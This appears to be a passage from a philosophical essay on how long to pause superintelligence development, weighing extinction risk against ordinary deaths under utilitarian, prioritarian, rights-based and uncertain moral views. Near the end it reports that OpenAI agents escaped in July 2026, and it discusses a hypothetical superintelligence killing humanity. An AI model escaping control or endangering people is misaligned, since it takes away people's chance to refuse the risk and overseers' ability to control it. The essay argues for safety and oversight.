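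Prioritarians may want to hurry more, for the sake of people like Maria, who has two years left to live. She can expect 1,120 more years if the launch happens now, but only 111 if it happens after five years. The 50-year pause looks worse to prioritarians than to almost anyone else, since nearly everyone who is now old or seriously ill would die before it ended.

### What is best if future people count

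Someone who holds the total view cares mainly about whether humanity survives, because almost everyone who could ever live has not been born yet. Compared with the five-year delay, the 50-year pause raises the chance of surviving the launch by 4.9 percentage points but postpones the benefits by 45 years. If only the years after a launch had value, and all had equal value, the 50-year pause would be better as long as humanity could last more than about 920 years.

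Bostrom (2003) drew the same lesson about settling space. Every year of delay loses an enormous amount of possible well-being, but utilitarians should still put the probability of eventual success ahead of speed. Bostrom (2026) favours haste only because it does not count future people.

Häggström quotes a still stronger claim by Bostrom from 2013, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. By that measure, cutting it from 5% to 0.1% would be worth 490 trillion lives, while about 2.8 billion people would die of ordinary causes in the extra 45 years. Häggström was extremely uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally, which is understandable because it could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today.

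The total view favours the 50-year pause over the five-year one only if waiting adds little other danger. Suppose that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, might wipe out humanity in any given year, and that superintelligence would end this danger. The longer pause is then better only if the yearly risk is below about 0.11%. One commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* thinks the chance of literal extinction from anything except AI is vanishingly small for the foreseeable future. If so, the longer pause is still better on the total view.

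A pause could also change the danger from AI itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops while the computing power available to it keeps growing. When it resumes, it passes through the later stages faster, so it spends less time at risk in each one. In the model, even a pause in which researchers learn nothing can reduce the total risk if it starts early, but it increases the risk if it starts after about 13 months. If going faster makes each stage much more dangerous, the rush after a pause could do more harm than good.

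Governments may also be unable to keep a 50-year promise. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), racing has an 80% chance of ending in global catastrophe, while a mutual pause that everyone obeys reduces this to 6.7% if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36. But the last review date that the agreement can support is around month 19, or month 26 if the countries match their safety research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), however, uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can sometimes be in each country's own interest, which would make a long one easier to keep.

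On the total view, whether never launching is best depends on how good the future would be without superintelligence. If people could live as long and as well without it, never launching would be slightly better than waiting 50 years, because it would avoid the 0.1% risk that would remain after the wait. But if a future without superintelligence would be worth less than 80% as much as one with it, even launching now would be better than never. That could easily be true if people needed superintelligence to settle other planets or to survive other dangers.

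### Permission instead of a ranking

The constraint on imposing risk determines which options a developer may choose, but it doesn't rank the options by value. Similarly, a law against theft forbids you to steal a car without determining which car you should buy.

Without authorisation, the constraint forbids all three launches if the limit is one in a million, since even the launch after 50 years carries a thousand times that risk. If the limit is 1%, it allows only the launch after 50 years. With valid authorisation, a developer may choose any of the three, including launching now, even if it was foolish to authorise it. The constraint always allows a developer never to launch, because that imposes no risk from AI, but this does not make it a good choice.

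People can therefore apply the constraint first and then use another standard to choose among the remaining options. With a 1% limit and no authorisation, only the 50-year pause and never launching remain. Someone who cares about living people would choose the 50-year pause, because it gives 429 expected years, compared with 40 for never launching. They would prefer the five-year delay, but the constraint rules it out.

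Wrongs can still differ in seriousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* points out that people punish some violations of duty more severely than others, although it may sound odd to call one absolute duty stricter than another. Launching at a 20% risk is worse than launching at 5%. If the highest permissible risk is one in a million, launching after 50 years is still wrong, but less so than either, even though it gives the average living person far fewer years of life.

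### When a pause may end

The constraint sets a condition for ending a pause rather than a fixed length. Suppose the risk falls by the same fraction each year, from 5% after five years to 0.1% after 50, and keeps falling at that rate. The risk would reach 1% after about 24 years and one in a million after about 130. If safety research went twice as fast after the fifth year, it would reach those levels after about 14 and 67 years. Valid authorisation could end the pause at any time.

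A strict condition can impose large losses on people alive today. A launch after 24 years would give the average person about 780 expected years, roughly 400 fewer than the five-year delay, and a launch after 130 years would give them only 93. Supporters of a rights-based pause should admit these losses, which give them a strong reason to want more money for safety research.

Several real proposals also set conditions without dates. The 2025 statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which now has over 71,000 signatures, requires scientific consensus and public support. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls for laboratories to agree to slow down until safety is demonstrably progressing faster than capabilities. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because safety could be improving faster than capabilities while the risk of catastrophe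 was still 10%.

Bostrom also prefers to let evidence determine the launch date rather than fix it in advance. In one of his models, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. The government launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing.

Tests like these are much better at catching terrible systems than at proving that a system is safe. A system with a 20% risk of failing each test would pass five in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and one with a 1% risk would pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a risk of one in a million with 95% confidence, researchers would need about three million passes in a row. A government that set such a strict limit would need a theoretical argument for safety, like the one physicists had that a nuclear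 explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

### Whether ordinary deaths could override the constraint

At today's death rate, about 3.1 billion people would die of ordinary causes during a 50-year pause. An absolutist would still uphold the constraint against imposing extinction risk without consent, in the spirit of Kant's "Better the whole people should perish". A threshold deontologist might set the constraint aside when enough lives are at stake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but you might be allowed to do so to save a thousand. Three billion deaths would exceed any threshold of that sort.

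But the people who would die during the pause are mostly the same people the launch would endanger, and governments would have decades to ask them what they want. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, report that some deontologists let constraints give way, especially when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. If people would agree to the launch, governments can ask for their consent, and nobody has to override their rights. If they would refuse, a developer who launches anyway is like a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient. This reply is incomplete, though, because dying people who had agreed to the launch could still lose their lives because others refused.

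The threshold might also depend on how serious the wrong is. On a "sliding scale", someone needs a much better reason to step on a baby than on a snail, and endangering everyone on earth is about as serious as a wrong can be. A simple model of this gives extra weight to each death that a developer causes, with the assumption that a successful launch ends ordinary deaths at once.

| | Ordinary deaths before launch | Expected deaths from the launch |
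|---|---|---|
| Launch after 5 years | 310 million | 400 million |
| Launch after 50 years | 3.1 billion | 8 million |

If all deaths count equally, the earlier launch is much better, with about 710 million deaths instead of 3.1 billion. The 50-year pause is better only if a death the developer causes counts for more than about seven ordinary deaths. Many people would accept a weight like that, since they think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that treating the constraint against killing as a weight makes this view hard to distinguish from a kind of consequentialism.

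The case for overriding the constraint gets stronger as the risk falls. At 0.1%, a launch would cause 8 million expected deaths, about as many as ordinary causes bring in seven weeks. Waiting for the risk to fall to one in a million would take another 80 years at the rate assumed above, and about 5 billion people would die in that time. Insisting on the stricter limit would look fanatical. A threshold deontologist can therefore forbid a launch at 20% risk and still refuse to demand near-perfect safety when too many people would die waiting for it.

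Some philosophers would reject adding up deaths across people. John Taurek argued that two deaths are not twice as bad as one, because nobody suffers both. If he is right, we can't total the deaths from a launch, and each person has to compare their own risks. For the average person, a 0.1% risk of dying from the launch is still much smaller than the roughly 0.8% chance of dying during a year of waiting.

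Thresholds can also give people bad incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, so pulling one more person into danger makes it permissible to kill someone to save them all. A developer that wanted to override the constraint could benefit from slow safety research, because a longer pause would mean more ordinary deaths, bringing the total closer to the threshold. Governments should not let a company use those deaths to justify ending a pause if the company itself neglected the research.

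### The charge that the case for delay is not utilitarian

Some utilitarians argue that the usual case for delay, which appeals to the long-term future, favours our own species and so isn't utilitarian. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to enjoy the future, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist and might build a civilisation of conscious machines with good lives. On this view, someone who cares impartially about all well-being has no reason to prefer humans to these machines.

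The charge depends on how good the machines' civilisation would be, not only on whether their lives have some value. If it would be 90% as good as a human one, the total view would still rank the 50-year pause above the five-year one, provided civilisation could last more than about 9,200 years. For a very long future, the ranking would reverse only if the machines' civilisation were about as good as humanity's, or better. Utilitarians who favour delay can reply that the machines might not be conscious or might pursue worthless goals, but they need evidence for this. Those who make the charge think nobody knows which civilisation would be better.

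In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. One could object that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a moral theory, since impartial morality was also unwelcome to slave owners. But even someone unsure whether utilitarianism is true has reason not to let a few utilitarians decide this for everyone.

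A defender of rights can accept the charge, because the rights-based case for a pause is not utilitarian. If someone kills a family and gives their house to a larger and happier one, the new family's happiness does not justify the killing to the people who died. The right belongs to individuals, and conscious AIs might have it too, so the argument doesn't favour one species. AIs that never existed because of a pause would have no complaint, for the reason Finneron-Burns gives about people who are never born.

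Defenders of rights who accept the charge cannot appeal to the trillions of future lives, and they have to admit that a long pause could be bad for most people alive today. In the invented example, the 50-year pause gives the average person about 750 fewer expected years of life than the five-year delay.

### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Many people find something right in several of these views. They could weight each moral consideration by the probability that it is correct, but Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, finds the results very implausible. Suppose you should not break a certain constraint even to save a million lives, and you think there is only a 1% chance that it forbids an act that would save 10,000 people. Since 1% of more than a million is more than 10,000, this method would require you to let them all die.

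How a pause ranks depends on how much weight the constraint carries. If its weight equaled 3.1 billion ordinary deaths, a 1% chance that the constraint was real would count for as much as 31 million deaths, about the number that occur during six months of waiting. But if its weight were infinite, even a tiny chance that it was real would justify waiting forever.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, offers a rule for absolute constraints that needs no such weights. In the simplest case, you should choose an option that is certainly permissible over one that has at least a 50% chance of breaking the constraint. Tarsney's example is someone with tickets to a big game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If the chance that they promised is at least 50%, they should help, because helping is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given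 level of value, and more likely to reach some levels.

With AI, this rule gives different answers depending on what the constraint forbids. If it forbids killing people, a launch with a 20% risk has only a 20% chance of breaking it, so the rule does not prohibit the launch. If it forbids imposing the risk, launching certainly does that, and the only doubt is whether doing so without authorisation is wrong. A developer who is at least 50% confident that it is wrong should not launch. The rule is less useful to governments, because banning superintelligence may also be impermissible, since it might wrong people like Maria by blocking their rescue.

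People who are unsure can also look for policies that several views support. In the invented example, the five-year delay beats launching now on both the person-affecting view and the total view, and the constraint forbids launching now without authorisation. People who disagree about whether a pause should last five years or 50 could therefore agree to start one. Governments could review the pause regularly to address fears of a permanent ban, and set strict conditions for ending it to address fears of an early launch.

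Gaining the ability to pause is even easier to agree on. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the American government to help with this (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement says society "may need the option to buy time" and asks for an international effort to develop the necessary tools (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Someone could sign it without deciding how long a pause should last, or even whether there should be one.

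In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls this ability "capability restraint". He says that developing AI safely requires it, along with better safety methods and better ways to measure risk. All three are useful on every view in the table. Even Bostrom, who is wary of long pauses, thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

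Supporters of these policies would still disagree about when to pause. Bostrom would delay the pause until a superintelligent system is ready, because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the system itself. The constraint may forbid building that system at all. If it escaped while researchers were studying it, as OpenAI's much weaker agents did in July 2026, the people it endangered would never have had a chance to refuse.
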